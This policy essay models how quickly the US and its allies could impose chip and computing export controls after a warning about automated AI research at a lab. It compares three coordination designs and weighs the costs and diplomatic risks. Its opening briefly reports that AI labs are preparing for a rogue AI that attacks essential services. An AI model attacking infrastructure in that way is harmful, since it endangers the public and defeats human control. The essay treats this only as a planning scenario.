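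Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories are also preparing for a rogue AI that attacks essential services. Their plans include how to educate Congress afterwards.

Governments could test a control package in an exercise much cheaper than the military ones they already hold. NATO's STEADFAST DUEL exercise in October 2026 involved all 32 members and about 8,000 people. A control exercise might need only a few dozen officials from each ally, including licensing staff, who would work with real drafts and a fictional company that refuses to hand over its data.

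### Three designs and a 30-day target

Suppose Washington warns Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea that AI systems now do most of the research at one American laboratory, and that progress there has doubled in speed since the autumn. It asks each country, by day 30, to stop approving exports of chips and tools to China, refuse to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese developers, and limit automated AI research in its own data centres. The table shows when export controls might start if each step took as long as a comparable step in earlier cases.

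| | Automatic trigger, with drafts | Duty to consult within 10 days, without drafts | Drafts, with no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | A joint panel checks the evidence | Ministers meet | Each government decides whether to act |
| Export controls start | About day 19 | About day 187 in Japan and day 227 in the Netherlands | Day 1 for a willing government, about day 113 for a reluctant one |
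| Likely cause of delay | Missing data, or a result just below the threshold | Writing the rules | Waiting for somebody else to go first |

Under the automatic design, the panel takes 18 days, the same length of time the June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted, and ministers sign the next day. If the laboratory took two weeks to provide its data, the controls would start on day 33 and miss the target. If the panel found that progress had become 1.8 times as fast, not twice, the allies would have no automatic response, even if the speed-up worried all of them. A minister could also refuse to sign, since a political promise to act automatically is hard to enforce.

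The duty to consult guarantees a meeting, which would have saved time in 2022, but it doesn't guarantee that allies will reach a decision. Even if everyone agreed on day 10, Japan and the Netherlands would still have to write their rules and put them into force, which in 2023 took Japan 177 days and the Netherlands 217.

Drafting the rules in advance would remove most of the delay between agreeing on controls and starting them. If Japan and the Netherlands again took 112 days to agree, their controls could start on about day 113. But with no duty to meet, each government might wait to see whether its competitors gave up sales first.

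South Korea might also stall because its government would have to decide whether five countries acting together count as the "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation" that its trade law now mentions. The limits on rented computing and domestic research could stall in any of these countries over whether the government has the legal power to impose them. Whichever design allies choose, they should settle this before a warning.

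The best choice is probably to draft the measures in advance and agree on a duty to consult. Ministers would meet by day 10, have up to 20 days to bargain, and be able to sign the same night they agreed. Allies could reserve automatic triggers for steps that are easy to reverse, such as compulsory reporting by laboratories and a 30-day freeze on new export licences.

### The case against preparing

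Preparation makes it easier to act, including on a warning that turns out to be wrong. At its 2025 rate of sales to China, ASML would sell about €1.6 billion of goods and services there in 60 days. If the controls ended quickly, many of those sales might only be delayed, but some customers would turn to Chinese suppliers and not come back. A fast reversal and a fund would limit the damage but not remove it, so allies have good reason to require stronger evidence for costly measures than for a short freeze.

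Buyers who know what would trigger a control can also stock up before it takes effect. Chinese imports of chip-making tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan. Keeping the package secret would help only until it leaked. A freeze on the day of the warning would work better, but only for items that already need a licence. Governments could also start now to limit each buyer of these items to its usual purchases.

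Allies may suspect that Washington's warning serves American companies. The Institute for Progress gives them some reason to, since it recommends tighter allied tool controls under the heading of extending the American lead. Allen and Goldston also report that, according to former American officials, allies do not really understand why Washington wants its China controls. The United States could address the suspicion by letting allied experts examine the evidence and by limiting its own laboratories on the day allied controls start. If it refused both, the suspicion would be reasonable.

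Controls aimed at China could also make an agreement with China harder. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, Beijing has already described the companies' proposals to slow down as a Cold War tactic. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says Amodei's plan ends with a global agreement, but China may see the plan's limits on chip exports as proof that the offer is insincere.

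The Institute for Progress replies that a larger lead would give Washington more influence in negotiations. It also wants the United States and China to use their AI dialogue to write common guidelines on automated research. There is some evidence that controls and agreements can coexist. In November 2024, two years into the chip controls, the two countries agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. But a limit on AI research would require both to give up far more than that agreement, which asked little of either.

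A worldwide pause would need more from China. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes halting production of chips that can train new leading models, while factories keep making chips that can only run approved models. Under the proposal, controls on lithography machines and rare earths would help enforce the halt. The allies control the supply of the machines, but China dominates the supply of rare earths, so the plan would work much better with its cooperation.

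The allies could therefore include in their package a promise to lift its export controls for any country that accepts the same limits and inspections as they do. The closest precedent is the truce of November 2025, in which Washington and Beijing each suspended some trade controls for a year, but neither had to let inspectors into its data centres.
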